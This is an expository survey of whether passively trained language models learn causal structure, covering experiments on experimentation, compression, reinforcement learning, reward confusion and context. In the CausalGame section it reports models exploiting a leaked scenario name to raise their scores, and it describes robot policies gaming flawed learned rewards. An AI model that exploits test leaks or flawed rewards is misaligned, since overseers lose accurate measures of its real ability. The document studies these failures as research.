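More recent language models can run simple experiments without example games to copy. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and models a machine and four objects, two of which could turn the machine on. In some trials either of those two was enough, and in others both were needed. Players could test any combination before naming the objects and the rule. GPT-5 got everything right in all 24 trials where one object was enough and in 22 of the 24 where both were needed. A weaker model, deepseek-chat, got everything right in 11 of the first kind and 1 of the second.

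GPT-5's results are good evidence that a language model can experiment at test time. They are weaker evidence about passive training, because models like GPT-5 also learn from their own attempts at problems during training.

Human participants who watched other people's tests learned a good deal, but less than those who ran the tests themselves. The watchers saw a replay of exactly the same tests and results. When the machine needed both objects, 45% of the watchers identified the right pair, compared with 69% of those who ran the tests. A random guess among all possible sets of objects would be right about 6% of the time. People probably learn more from a test when it answers a question they already have. A network in pretraining has no such questions, so it is hard to say whether it faces the same disadvantage.

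Xun studied systems in which a hidden confounder made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. Xun trained small networks to predict what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. Each question came with four records from the same system, which were all observations, all results of experiments on X, or two of each. The networks had no influence on the data, so the training was passive.

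| Records that came with each question | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 of 50 systems | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations and two experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments | 41 | 5 | 4 |

With experiments alone, there were few reversals, no more than noise in the records would produce. The network that received both kinds of record often followed the misleading correlation. When Xun removed the observations from its input, without any further training, it got 7 of 9 systems right. When Xun instead doubled the number of experimental records, it got only 4 of 8. The network had apparently learned how to use experiments but tended not to when a correlation was also available.

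This makes the appeal to recorded experiments less reassuring, because a text corpus contains far more casual reports of correlations than reports of controlled trials, and a prompt can easily contain both. However, Xun designed these systems so that the correlation always had the wrong sign, and the main networks had only about 26 million parameters. The networks were also given no text explaining why an experiment deserves more trust than an observation, whereas a language model is trained on many such explanations.

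### Does compression favour true causes?

Another argument for passive training is based on compression and does not rely on recorded experiments. A model that predicts well has in effect found a compact description of its data, and a true causal explanation can be very compact. Sunshine explains why people wear shorts, eat ice cream and use sunscreen, while a model without any notion of sunshine needs a separate rule for each pair. The argument is that as models get better at compression, they drop these shortcuts, which take too much information to describe, and keep the true causal structure.

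*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) proposes a formal version of this idea. It measures the complexity K of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A causal graph is then acceptable only if the shortest description of all the variables together consists of a separate description of how each one depends on its direct causes:

K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) ≈ Σⱼ K(P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ))

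If no graph meets this condition, some other explanation may be right, such as a hidden common cause.

The diary of shorts and ice cream shows when the argument works. We can roughly measure an explanation's length by counting the probabilities it has to specify. The table does this for three explanations, assuming that people have the same habits everywhere and only the weather differs. The last column gives the rate of ice cream buying that each explanation predicts, based on the original diary, if the seller hands out shorts every day.

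| Explanation | One place | Three places | 100 places | Prediction if the seller hands out shorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorts make people buy ice cream | 3 | 9 | 300 | 83% |
| Shorts cause a hidden mood, which makes people buy ice cream | 5 | 11 | 302 | 83% |
| A hidden cause, such as sun, leads to both | 5 | 7 | 104 | 57.5% |

Suppose sunny weather is the hidden common cause of people wearing shorts and eating ice cream. This explanation needs four numbers for people's habits, which apply everywhere, and one more for each place, the share of sunny days. An explanation in which shorts and ice cream are directly linked needs three new numbers for each place, because the link changes with the climate. Across many places, the true explanation, sunny weather, is therefore by far the shortest.

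With only one diary, however, the shortest explanation is the false one. Pooling the diaries from all 100 places without labels has the same result, because it in effect creates one large diary. The compression argument therefore depends on whether the model can tell from the surrounding text where each passage comes from, or whether the record contains enough other traces of the weather.

The hidden mood raises another difficulty. For a single place, it needs as many numbers as the hidden sun and fits the diary equally well, but it implies the opposite advice for the seller. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that the formal condition by itself cannot distinguish between causal graphs of this sort. Distinguishing them requires the further assumption that the separate mechanisms in a system contain no information about each other. The mood explanation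 violates this assumption across many places, because how often people wear shorts and how shorts affect their mood would have to change together in just the right way.

Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so practical methods use approximations and limited samples. Neural networks also don't search directly for the shortest description. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* cites research showing that they tend to prefer simple functions but can also memorise random labels. A false theory can also be compact if its believers are consistent.

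Even a perfectly compressed model would keep the link between shorts and ice cream, because that link still improves predictions whenever a passage leaves out the weather. The best predictor would therefore contain both the correlation and the reason for it. Compression may give a model the knowledge to advise the seller correctly, but it does not ensure that the model uses this knowledge when choosing an action.

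### Finding the missing cause

The forum comment *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence* raises a related objection to the argument from the two climates. That argument treats the weather as missing because the diary has no column for it, but a deep network can form its own variable for whatever makes shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together. Mendel similarly inferred that hereditary factors existed without being able to observe them. The comment accepts that discovering a hidden factor does not enable anyone to change it. Changing hereditary factors had to wait for the discovery of DNA and, later, gene editing.

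Defenders of the lasting limit reply that a passively trained model can infer possible hidden variables, but without domain labels or data from interventions it cannot determine which of them is correct, or what value the variable has in a given case. They add that Mendel's example supports them, because he needed to intervene, by choosing which pea plants to cross, to make his discovery.

Suppose the diary also has a column for sunscreen. Three yes-or-no columns have eight combinations, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. A single hidden cause that has two values and influences each habit separately also has seven unknowns: how often it occurs, and how likely each of the three habits is with and without it. If the diary is long enough and there really is one such cause, a learner can work out all seven, apart from which of the two values to call "sunny". So the objection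 is right that a model can discover a good deal about something nobody recorded.

But the direction of influence is still uncertain. Perhaps wearing shorts puts people in a holiday mood, which leads them to buy ice cream and use sunscreen. This explanation also has seven unknowns and fits the diary exactly as well. The hidden variable has the same frequency and the same relation to each habit, and only the direction of influence between it and the shorts is reversed. The two explanations again imply opposite advice for the seller, who could not tell which is right even with a million more days of the same diary.

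The reply therefore holds for purely observational records without labels, unless another assumption rules out the alternatives. It fails when the record includes the right extra information. Labelled diaries from several climates would favour the sun, as explained above, and so would records from a few days on which a coin toss decided what people wore. One sentence saying that clothes don't affect the weather would also be enough, if the model understood it and could tell that the hidden variable was the weather. Text contains many such sentences about familiar causes.

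Text cannot help in this way with causes that nobody has identified or described. Suppose experienced doctors give a drug to patients who look a certain way to them, but never record that impression in their notes. A model trained on the notes might detect that something unrecorded affects both the prescriptions and the outcomes, but to determine the drug's effect on the other patients, it would need trial results or a way to test the drug.

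### What the model must be able to do or read

Passive training can therefore be enough if the model is free to experiment when it meets a new problem. The agents in the five-variable systems could try everything once before anything was at stake, so a bad experiment did no harm. A programming agent with a test copy of the software can similarly change one line, see what breaks and undo the change. An agent that prescribes drugs or moves money usually cannot experiment this safely.

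Without that freedom, the model has to rely on interventions that other people have recorded. They must involve the action in question, under conditions similar enough to the model's own, and the record must show how people chose whom or what to intervene on. A trial of a drug in adults may provide little evidence about its effect in children, however many other trials are in the training data. The model also has to give the trial more weight than the correlations around it, which Xun's networks often failed to do when they had both.

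## The case that a modest amount of interaction repairs the fault

The data used to train Xun's networks didn't show what would happen if someone acted on the misleading correlation. A model that acts can test the correlation by lowering X, which the correlation suggests will raise Y. If Y falls instead, the result contradicts the correlation.

Some researchers therefore expect passive training to supply the knowledge, and a shorter phase of acting and seeing the results to correct the causal errors. Douglas and colleagues argue that learning the rules of a game or the grammar of a language takes a lot of data, which a fixed record can supply, and that removing a delusion afterwards should take comparatively little.

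Developers already train models in roughly this order, first on fixed data and then on the models' own outputs. In 2024, Douglas and colleagues described the second step as central to many of the methods that turn text predictors into assistants. These methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings determine the reward. Developers also use reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did for its reasoning model R1. Few leading assistants have therefore learned only from fixed data. But these forms of training differ in how much a model can learn about the effects of its actions. Running a model's code shows what the code does, whereas a rater who likes a business plan has usually not tried it.

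### Why acting helps

When a model chooses an action, its choice can depend only on its input and on chance. Let h be everything the model received before it chose action a. A hidden fact can then influence a only through h, so

P(Y | a, h) = P(Y | do(a), h)

Given h, observing one of the model's own actions therefore leads to the same predictions as intervening to set that action. The equation can fail for an expert's recorded actions, because the expert may have known things not in h. A log of the model's own actions can mislead in the same way if it leaves out part of h, such as a weather forecast.

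Suppose an agent runs the ice cream business and tosses a coin each day to decide about the shorts. After 100 days, the rates of ice cream buying with and without shorts will usually differ by less than 20 percentage points. The original diary showed a difference of 46 points, so 100 days of acting are enough to reject a conclusion that 2,000 days of watching seemed to support. This is the main reason to hope that a modest amount of interaction will repair the fault.

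The effect of those 100 days depends on how the developers use them. If the developers pool the new days with the diary and apply ERM, the model will predict ice cream on 81% of days with shorts and 38% of days without, almost the same as before. The new days have more influence if the model trains on them last, or if reinforcement learning rewards the agent for its profits. Shorts cost money and bring in no sales, so an agent rewarded for profit will learn to stop handing them out. It can learn this without learning that the weather was responsible.

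Continued ERM on fresh logs does not have the same effect, because it may only replace one misleading correlation with another. If fashions change and people now wear shorts mainly to the gym on dull days, a seller with a retrained model would conclude that shorts put people off ice cream. Those who argue for a lasting limit think continual online training where the model is deployed would be better, but they leave open whether even that would be enough.

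Some evidence suggests that pretrained models need few corrective examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* that early pretrained language models such as BERT resisted misleading correlations better than models trained from scratch, because they generalised from a small number of counterexamples. The advantage disappeared when there were too few counterexamples. An agent can create its own counterexamples, but only if it sometimes acts against its existing habits.

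### Retraining on successful attempts

Douglas and colleagues analyse a simple form of online training. A model plays a game many times, the developers keep the games that earned a reward, and the model trains on those. Then the cycle repeats. If π is the current policy and R = 1 means that the game earned the reward, the next policy chooses action a in situation s with probability

π_new(a | s) = P_π(a | s, R = 1)

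In the card game, a model that imitates the winners among random players usually starts with a heart, because few random players complete the winning set of three diamonds. But the model does complete the set, so when it plays, a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time. Retraining the model on only its winning games therefore doubles the odds of a first diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 after one round, then to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9 in later rounds.

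Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges on an optimal policy in finite games where the model can see the state. The starting policy must give every action some chance in every situation, because an action the model never tries cannot appear among its successes. Unlike DAgger or the teaching signal Ortega and colleagues propose, the process needs no expert to label the model's mistakes.

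In the padlock experiment, Douglas and colleagues tested how retraining affects self-delusion. They let the overconfident model play, labelled its failed attempts as failures, and trained it on the results. The gap between its predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

Learning from its own attempts made the model's expectations more accurate but hardly changed its success rate at opening the lock, which rose from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model that learned only from random moves, for as many training steps in total, succeeded just 0.05% of the time. The first model had learned the ten settings that never changed by training on the experts' recordings, and it learned from its own attempts that its guesses about the other five could be wrong. Supporters of the combined approach expect the two sources to contribute in these different ways.

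In a second experiment, a model learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played as if it were going to win. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised its average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first. Its score when it moved second rose from 0.62 to 0.68, although it had moved first in all the games used for retraining. Douglas and colleagues also measured how much the model's ordinary play differed from its play when it aimed to win. According to their theory, this difference should eventually vanish, but it fell after the first round and rose again after the second. They had not yet extended the experiments to full-scale language models.

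### Language models before and after reinforcement learning

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, ran a similar comparison with real language models, using Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the main task, the prompt describes a room with several buttons, each with its own average reward, and the model has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. The prompt also lists the model's earlier presses and their rewards, and the model writes out its reasoning before each new press.

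The smallest model tended to choose whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards. When Schmied and colleagues showed it histories that repeated one button many times, it chose that button 96% of the time. This resembles the driving policy that keeps braking because its brake light is on, and they likewise suspect that supervised pretraining causes it. The largest model chose the repeated button only 14% of the time, so pretraining does not produce the habit equally at every size.

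They then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own reasoning and the rewards that followed. For both models, this narrowed the gap between the reward they earned and the reward from always pressing the best button. When a button appeared up to ten times in the prepared history, the smallest model's tendency to repeat it fell from 70% to 35%. The tendency remained stronger after many repetitions.

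Reinforcement learning improved exploration less. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried about 40% of them before training and just over half afterwards. An extra reward for each new button raised the share to 70%. Rewarding good results therefore did not teach the model to explore well, although exploration is what exposes an agent's wrong expectations.

The largest model had another problem, which Schmied and colleagues call the knowing-doing gap. They asked it to write out a standard algorithm called UCB, which favours buttons that have given high rewards or that the player has rarely tried, then calculate each button's score and act on the scores. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button in only about a fifth of cases, and in more than half it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. This supports the sceptics' distinction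 between explaining a method correctly and using it to make decisions. These figures are for the model without reinforcement learning, which Schmied and colleagues applied only to the smaller models.

In tic-tac-toe, the smallest model went from losing nearly every game against a strong search program to drawing on average. It needed a list of the legal moves to play this well.

Schmied and colleagues also trained a model by supervised learning on 32,000 recorded games played by UCB, and the model did about as well as UCB itself. Passive training worked because UCB, like the experimenting expert that Lampinen and colleagues used, bases its choices only on what is in the record. The study therefore shows that reinforcement learning can improve a language model's decisions, but not that interaction was necessary in this task.

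### When the reward is confused too

Reinforcement learning can correct a model's mistakes only if the reward reflects what people want. For tasks with no automatic check, developers often train a second model on a fixed set of human preferences to supply the reward. That model can make the same kind of mistake as a cloned policy. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion.

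Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks. Their reward models learned from pairs of recorded attempts, A and B, each labelled with the better one. The probability of preferring B depends on the total rewards r that the model assigns to each:

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

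Training fits the reward function r to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Two reward functions that assign the same total to every recorded attempt fit those preferences equally well, however much they differ on other attempts.

One task was to feed a person with a spoon. The true reward should be highest when the spoon is close to the mouth. But in nearly all the recordings the spoon stayed in front of the person's face, so a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth fit the data just as well. The reward model learned this second rule, and so gave its highest rewards when the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head.

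Each reward model learned from more than 52,000 comparisons and predicted new ones accurately. Tien and colleagues then used each model to train a robot policy by reinforcement learning, and trained another policy on the true reward as a baseline.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
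| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked, since the failing policies scored higher on the learned rewards than the successful ones did. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun, which earned 45.0 points from the reward model, while a policy that usually reached the target earned 3.4. The policies acted and received feedback throughout, but the feedback came from a model trained on old recordings, so acting led them into situations where that model was wrong.

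Tien and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the problem, so the results do not measure how common it is. They recommend collecting data that covers more situations and repeatedly asking for new preferences during training. A person who saw the spoon go behind someone's head could then correct the reward model. This extends DAgger's idea from the policy to the reward. Checking results directly with a program avoids errors learned from preferences, but even a correct reward cannot distinguish between two goals that always coincide during training.

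Some preference training, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), involves no interaction. In DPO, developers take a fixed set of paired responses and train the model to make the better one in each pair more likely. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared DPO with two other methods that trained on fixed data: supervised tuning and a related preference method called KTO. They used Llama models of three sizes and planted misleading patterns in either 10% or 90% of the examples.

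No method was consistently safer. In one test, the preferred reply to the affected questions about a document was always "no answer". When the share of such examples rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 47% to 11% with supervised tuning, from 31% to 20% with KTO, and from 31% to 28% with DPO. In another test, the planted pattern kept the correct answers to arithmetic problems between 1 and 5. DPO's accuracy hardly changed, going from 79% to 78%, while KTO's fell from 80% to 75% and supervised tuning's rose from 54% to 64%.

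Shuieh and colleagues did not test interaction, so their results do not count against it. The results do show that training after pretraining may simply add another fixed record, with its own misleading correlations. Preference training is therefore weak evidence that a model's causal errors have been repaired.

### Acting without finding the cause

If current training already repaired most causal confusion, leading models should do well when they can run their own experiments. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 language models in a game about designing drones. The model decides how strongly to protect each of seven drone parts, such as the engine and antenna, so that as many drones as possible survive their missions. It can test designs on up to 200 drones in at most ten batches. It then submits a report explaining its choice and a final design, which is flown on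 1,000 drones.

The 14 scenarios come in two families. In the first, a working antenna emits signals that help the enemy find the drone. The player sees damage only on drones that return, many of which have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna, the obvious response, makes the drone easier to detect. In the second, hidden electromagnetic interference affects both how high drones fly and whether they fail, so altitude and survival are correlated even though altitude does not destroy the drones.

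The best possible designs achieve survival rates of 78% to 85%, depending on the family. For most scenarios, Chen and colleagues set the winning threshold five to eight points below the best possible rate, with a larger margin for the hardest ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, at 68.0%, compared with 49.0% for submitting the initial design unchanged and 52.0% for choosing a design at random. So the models learned something useful, but on average they all fell short of winning.

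The best possible rate is a demanding standard because it assumes complete knowledge of how the game works. A design with a true survival rate of 70% can easily score from 50% to 90% in a batch of 20 drones. Even a perfect experimenter might not find the best design with 200 drones, so part of the shortfall may be due to limited data rather than poor causal reasoning.

The reports give more direct evidence about understanding. Chen and colleagues had other language models grade them for causal reasoning, and only 5% to 7% of sessions received credit. These grades are somewhat uncertain because the judges agreed only moderately on this. In the family with hidden interference, just two sessions came close to the best possible survival rate, and neither report identified the cause.

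The designs support the same conclusion. In about three quarters of the sessions with the antenna problem, the model tried no more than two settings for at least one part. In roughly a tenth of them, it found a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a stronger one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with an antenna strength of 5 but submitted a design with a strength of 10.

Understanding the cause also had practical value. Among designs that scored between 75% and 85% in the small test batches, the final fleet did on average 3.0 points better than the test batches if the report identified the cause, and 4.5 points worse if it did not. The drop would be expected if the model had picked a design that was lucky in a small batch. A model can therefore raise its score by trial and error and still have a poor idea of what to do next.

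In the scenarios where models saw a biased sample of surviving drones, those that could run their own tests did slightly worse than those that received all the data at once, averaging 63.8% survival against 65.4%. Chen and colleagues suggest that a biased first impression led to badly chosen tests, whose results then reinforced it. With balanced samples, the two averages were almost equal, at 72.5% and 72.6%. The two groups also had different tools and instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of running tests.

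The shortfall may have several causes. Chen and colleagues did not compare the same models before and after online training, so the training may have helped a good deal without eliminating the shortfall. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. More reasoning did not reliably help within the GPT-5.5 family, where survival was 66.8% at the standard setting, 67.8% at a higher one and 65.4% at the highest.

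Rewarding models for winning this game might not teach them its causal structure either. In early runs, the software accidentally revealed the name of the hidden scenario. Models that found the name used it to raise their survival rates by an average of 18.5 points. Chen and colleagues removed the leak before collecting their main results, but an agent trained on the original version could have earned more reward by searching the software than by experimenting with drones.

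### Telling one's own words from inserted text

Training a model on its own outputs should reduce self-delusion by teaching it that its words are not evidence of hidden expert knowledge. A model that can recognise its own words has a better chance of applying this lesson only to them. Developers normally mark which parts of a conversation the model wrote, but they can also insert other text into those parts, so they can test whether a model recognises its own words without relying on the markers.

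Africa, Souly and colleagues report in *Prefill awareness* that this ability is shallow and varies between models and data sets. In a fuller follow-up study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster games. They kept only questions on which a model's preference was stable, then inserted text in the model's name that argued for the other option.

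When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing text that was its own. A more helpful prompt raised detection of inserted reasoning to 95%. In about half the cases with inserted reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference, often without identifying the text as inserted. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether it noticed an insertion. Its return to its usual preference depended mainly on whether the inserted preference was unfamiliar.

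Models can therefore distinguish their own past outputs from inserted text to some extent, but they partly rely on superficial clues. On records of programming work, some models were more likely to label the work as their own when it had succeeded. Hidden formatting tags also affected the answers. These results do not show how a model uses text that it identifies as its own. The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models may rely on such text too much.

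### A remedy that uses assumptions instead

In *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to correct a pretrained model without interaction. Their example is a classifier that judges whether product reviews are positive. In the training data, reviews that mention Amazon are mostly positive, so the classifier treats the name as a sign of praise. It fails when reviews that mention Amazon later become mostly negative.

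They attribute such failures to a hidden factor u that affects both the text x and the label Y. In any set of conditions σ, the best prediction from the text is

P(Y | x; σ) = Σ_u P(Y | u, x) · P(u | x; σ)

Only the second factor on the right changes when conditions change. Yu and colleagues therefore aim for P(Y | do(x)), which replaces that factor with P(u), the overall frequency of each value of the hidden variable. The same change of weights separates seeing from doing in the ice cream example. In both cases, the training data alone do not determine the answer when nobody has recorded the hidden variable.

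Yu and colleagues fill the gap with assumptions about the model's internal representations of a text. They compare the representations from before and after fine-tuning, and assume that whatever the two share comes from a stable cause C of the label. They then extract low-level features Φ, such as traces of the source, and assume that these affect the label only through C. They also assume that the relation between the label and its causes stays the same when conditions change.

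To classify a review, the method estimates C from that review but takes Φ from many other reviews, and averages the resulting predictions. Suppose half of all reviews mention Amazon, and a lukewarm review is positive 80% of the time if it mentions Amazon and 30% of the time if it doesn't. An ordinary classifier would predict 80% or 30%, depending on whether the review mentions Amazon. The adjusted classifier would predict 55% either way.

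In tests on text with planted correlations, a BERT-based version of the method did better than general methods for handling unfamiliar conditions. The method needs data from only one domain and no domain labels, so it is easier to apply than risk extrapolation. But the tests involved classifying text, so they do not show that the method would help an agent choose actions.

Yu and colleagues describe C as a learned stand-in for the stable cause and do not claim that real language follows their causal graph. The assumption about shared representations may be the hardest to satisfy. If the pretraining text already associated Amazon with praise, both representations could contain that association, and the method would treat it as part of the stable cause.

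## Whether context can stand in for missing domain labels

Yu and colleagues do without domain labels by making assumptions about a model's internal representations. A language model may manage without labels more simply, because it rarely has to interpret a sentence in isolation and the preceding text often indicates the sentence's source. This gives a reason to doubt one premise of the argument for a lasting limit, that a model trained on pooled, unlabelled data has to give one compromise answer for all its sources.

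### Five passers-by

In the example of the two climates, the model received one entry at a time. For a person in shorts, it predicted ice cream with a probability of 0.83, which was wrong in both places. Suppose the entries from each place stay together in the training data, and the model reads them in order, as it would read a document. Before it predicts, it has seen five other passers-by in the same place, each on a different day, and four of them wore shorts.

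People wear shorts on 73% of days in the sunny place and 17% of days in the dull one. If the two places were equally likely to begin with, the odds in favour of the sunny place are now

(0.73 / 0.17)⁴ × (0.27 / 0.83) ≈ 111 to 1

A sixth person in shorts multiplies these odds by 0.73/0.17 again, to about 475 to 1. The prediction for that person moves from 0.83 to 0.89, which is correct for the sunny place. Nobody supplied a domain label. The training method is still ERM, but the model with the lowest average loss now uses the earlier entries.

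The seller would get bad advice, as with an explicit label for the place, because the day's weather still affects both clothes and purchases.

The five people walked past on different days. If they had walked past on the same day as the sixth, their clothes would have been evidence about that day's weather, with odds of about 910 to 1 in favour of sun. The model would then predict ice cream at 90% whatever the sixth person wore.

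| What the model has seen | Prediction with shorts | Prediction without shorts | True rate if the seller decides about the shorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 37% | 57.5% |
| Five people on different days | 89% | 67% | 83% |
| Five people on the same day | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Context can correct advice about actions, but only if it reveals the confounder itself. That is easiest when the confounder stays the same throughout the context.

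Context can also make predictions worse once the model acts. Suppose the seller is in the dull place and hands shorts to six people on six different days. A model that treats these shorts as ordinary clothing will favour the sunny place by more than 6,000 to 1 and put the chance of an ice cream sale at 89%. The true rate is 31.5%, so the model does worse than one that ignores context and predicts 83%. Even if only two of the six people buy ice cream, the model's odds still favour the sunny place by 58 to 1. This is the same self-delusion that Swamy and colleagues found in offline learners.

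### Whether networks make the inference

Bayes' rule shows what the best predictor would do, but a trained network may do something else. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, tested this on 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each. The data were triplets of symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects, in random order. Each effect matched the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three alphabets the triplet used. At 0.8, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause matches it, two effects that agree give 16 to 1, and two that disagree cancel out.

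For one alphabet, the networks never learned during training from a cause that came after both effects. They still predicted the cause in that position in a roughly Bayesian way, with an error about ten times their overall error but far below that of a random baseline. So even a very small network can carry over a way of weighing evidence from one setting to another. However, the training did include the cause in other positions, whereas the diary never mentions the weather. Mohammadpour and Franke also stress that recovering causes from such data has general limits.

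### In-context risk minimisation

The fullest case for treating context as a domain label comes from Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*. They start from in-context learning, the ability of language models to adapt to a task from material in the prompt, with no change to their weights. Their method, In-Context Risk Minimization (ICRM), applies this to problems such as image classification. At each training step it picks one domain e and draws a sequence of inputs from it. A transformer then learns to predict each label from the current input and the earlier ones, by minimising

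Σⱼ ℓ(h(xⱼ; x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁), yⱼ)

where ℓ is the loss and h the model. At test time, inputs from an unfamiliar domain arrive one by one without labels, and the model uses those it has already received.

Gupta and colleagues prove that without any context the ideal version of this model is the same as the ERM model. As the context from a training domain grows, its loss falls to that of a model that knows the domain:

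H(Y | X, C) → H(Y | X, E)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the label Y, C is the context and E is the domain. Using the context this way beats ERM whenever the domain carries information about Y that the input X does not. The proof assumes that a long enough context reveals everything about the domain that matters for the prediction.

For unfamiliar domains, the theory shows only that a suitable learner exists when there are two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The new domain must also be closer to some training domain than to any training domain with its class labels swapped. Some condition like this is unavoidable, because swapping the class labels doesn't change the unlabelled inputs.

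Gupta and colleagues compared ICRM with ERM on four image benchmarks. They also trained a version of ICRM that needs no domain labels, because its training sequences mix all the domains. The table gives average accuracy on unfamiliar domains.

| Benchmark | What differs between domains | ERM | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 100 earlier inputs | Mixed training, 100 earlier inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
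| FEMNIST (handwriting) | Writer | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST (digits) | Angle | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 (tumour slides) | Hospital | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C (objects) | Type of image damage | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The biggest gain, on the tumour slides, has little to do with recognising the hospital, because ICRM does just as well there with no context and after training on mixed sequences. Gupta and colleagues think training with context produced better image features. The handwriting results are better evidence of domain inference, since the gain appears only when the context includes other characters by the same writer, and most of it disappears after training on mixed sequences. The rotated digits show a smaller average gain of the same kind, though accuracy at the worst angle rose from 80.8% to 88.8%.

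ICRM uses context in place of the domain label at test time, but it still needs labels in training to build sequences from a single domain. Text pretraining largely has such sequences without labels, because a document usually has one source. It would lose this advantage if developers shuffled together sentences from different documents.

One of their examples shows context correcting a causal estimate as well as a forecast. The outcome depends on an input x₁ and on the domain's average of a second input x₂:

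y = α·x₁ + β·(average of x₂ in the domain) + noise

If x₁ and x₂ are correlated, a model trained with ERM on the two inputs misestimates α because the average is missing. A model that can infer the average from context gets α right. The missing cause is constant within each domain, as the weather was for five people on the same day. In this example, Gupta and colleagues gave the model the average directly, so they did not show that a network would infer it from context. They also warn that a model may use context to exploit harmful correlations that happen to predict well in a particular domain.

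### Where context fails to help

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when context, a batch of other inputs from the same domain, can improve a prediction. The batch has to add information about the domain beyond what the input provides, and the domain has to add information about the outcome beyond what the input provides. Under pure covariate shift the second condition fails, so context cannot help.

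Both conditions can fail on real data. In PACS, a collection of pictures in several styles, a single picture was enough to identify the domain, and context did not help. In OfficeHome, another image collection, even giving the model the true domain label did not improve its answers.

Müller and colleagues also predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, using a model with context that was trained without winter data. Its squared error rose from 2.09 in the seasons it was trained on to 5.7 in winter, about as bad as the 6.08 of a model without context.

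In the climate example, context could even make forecasts worse in a new place. Suppose 40% of days in a third town are sunny, and the model treats the original two climates as the only possibilities. People there wear shorts on 38% of days, which is closer to the rate for the dull place. After enough passers-by, the model will put almost all its probability on the dull place and predict ice cream at 56% for a person in shorts. The correct figure is 80%, so the pooled answer of 83% would have been much closer.

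Training on more climates should reduce this error. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) found that models that predict how their surroundings change could learn a new environment from context only if they had trained on diverse environments and the context was long enough. Networks may also fail to use context that would help. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that an in-context learner trained in the usual way on a single classification task ignored the context and memorised the task. The paper's remedy is to train on prompts in which the misleading feature behaves differently in the examples than in the question.

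Context can be enough to show that a domain is unfamiliar even when it isn't enough to determine the right prediction. In the bicycle data, the batch was enough to identify winter as new with no errors, while single inputs gave results little better than chance. Müller and colleagues applied this to the coloured digits from the risk extrapolation work. Their system used a colour-based model in familiar domains and switched to a shape-based one when the batch looked unfamiliar. It scored 84.1% in the familiar domains and 73.1% in the reversed one, where the colour-based model alone scored 10.2%. But they assumed that the shape-based model was already available, and finding such a model is most of the problem.

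### Supplying part of the label

Web pages come with an address, so developers can give a language model a partial domain label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of pretraining. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. Without this last stage, a model tested without site names averaged 50.3% on ten standard benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary pretraining.

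With the last stage included, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7%. An ordinary model needed 50% more data to reach the same score. Replacing each name with a random string worked equally well, so the benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together. The names also let users steer the model. On a test of everyday knowledge, it scored 7.3 points higher when the questions followed the address of a trivia site than when they followed the address of a forum known for offensive posts.

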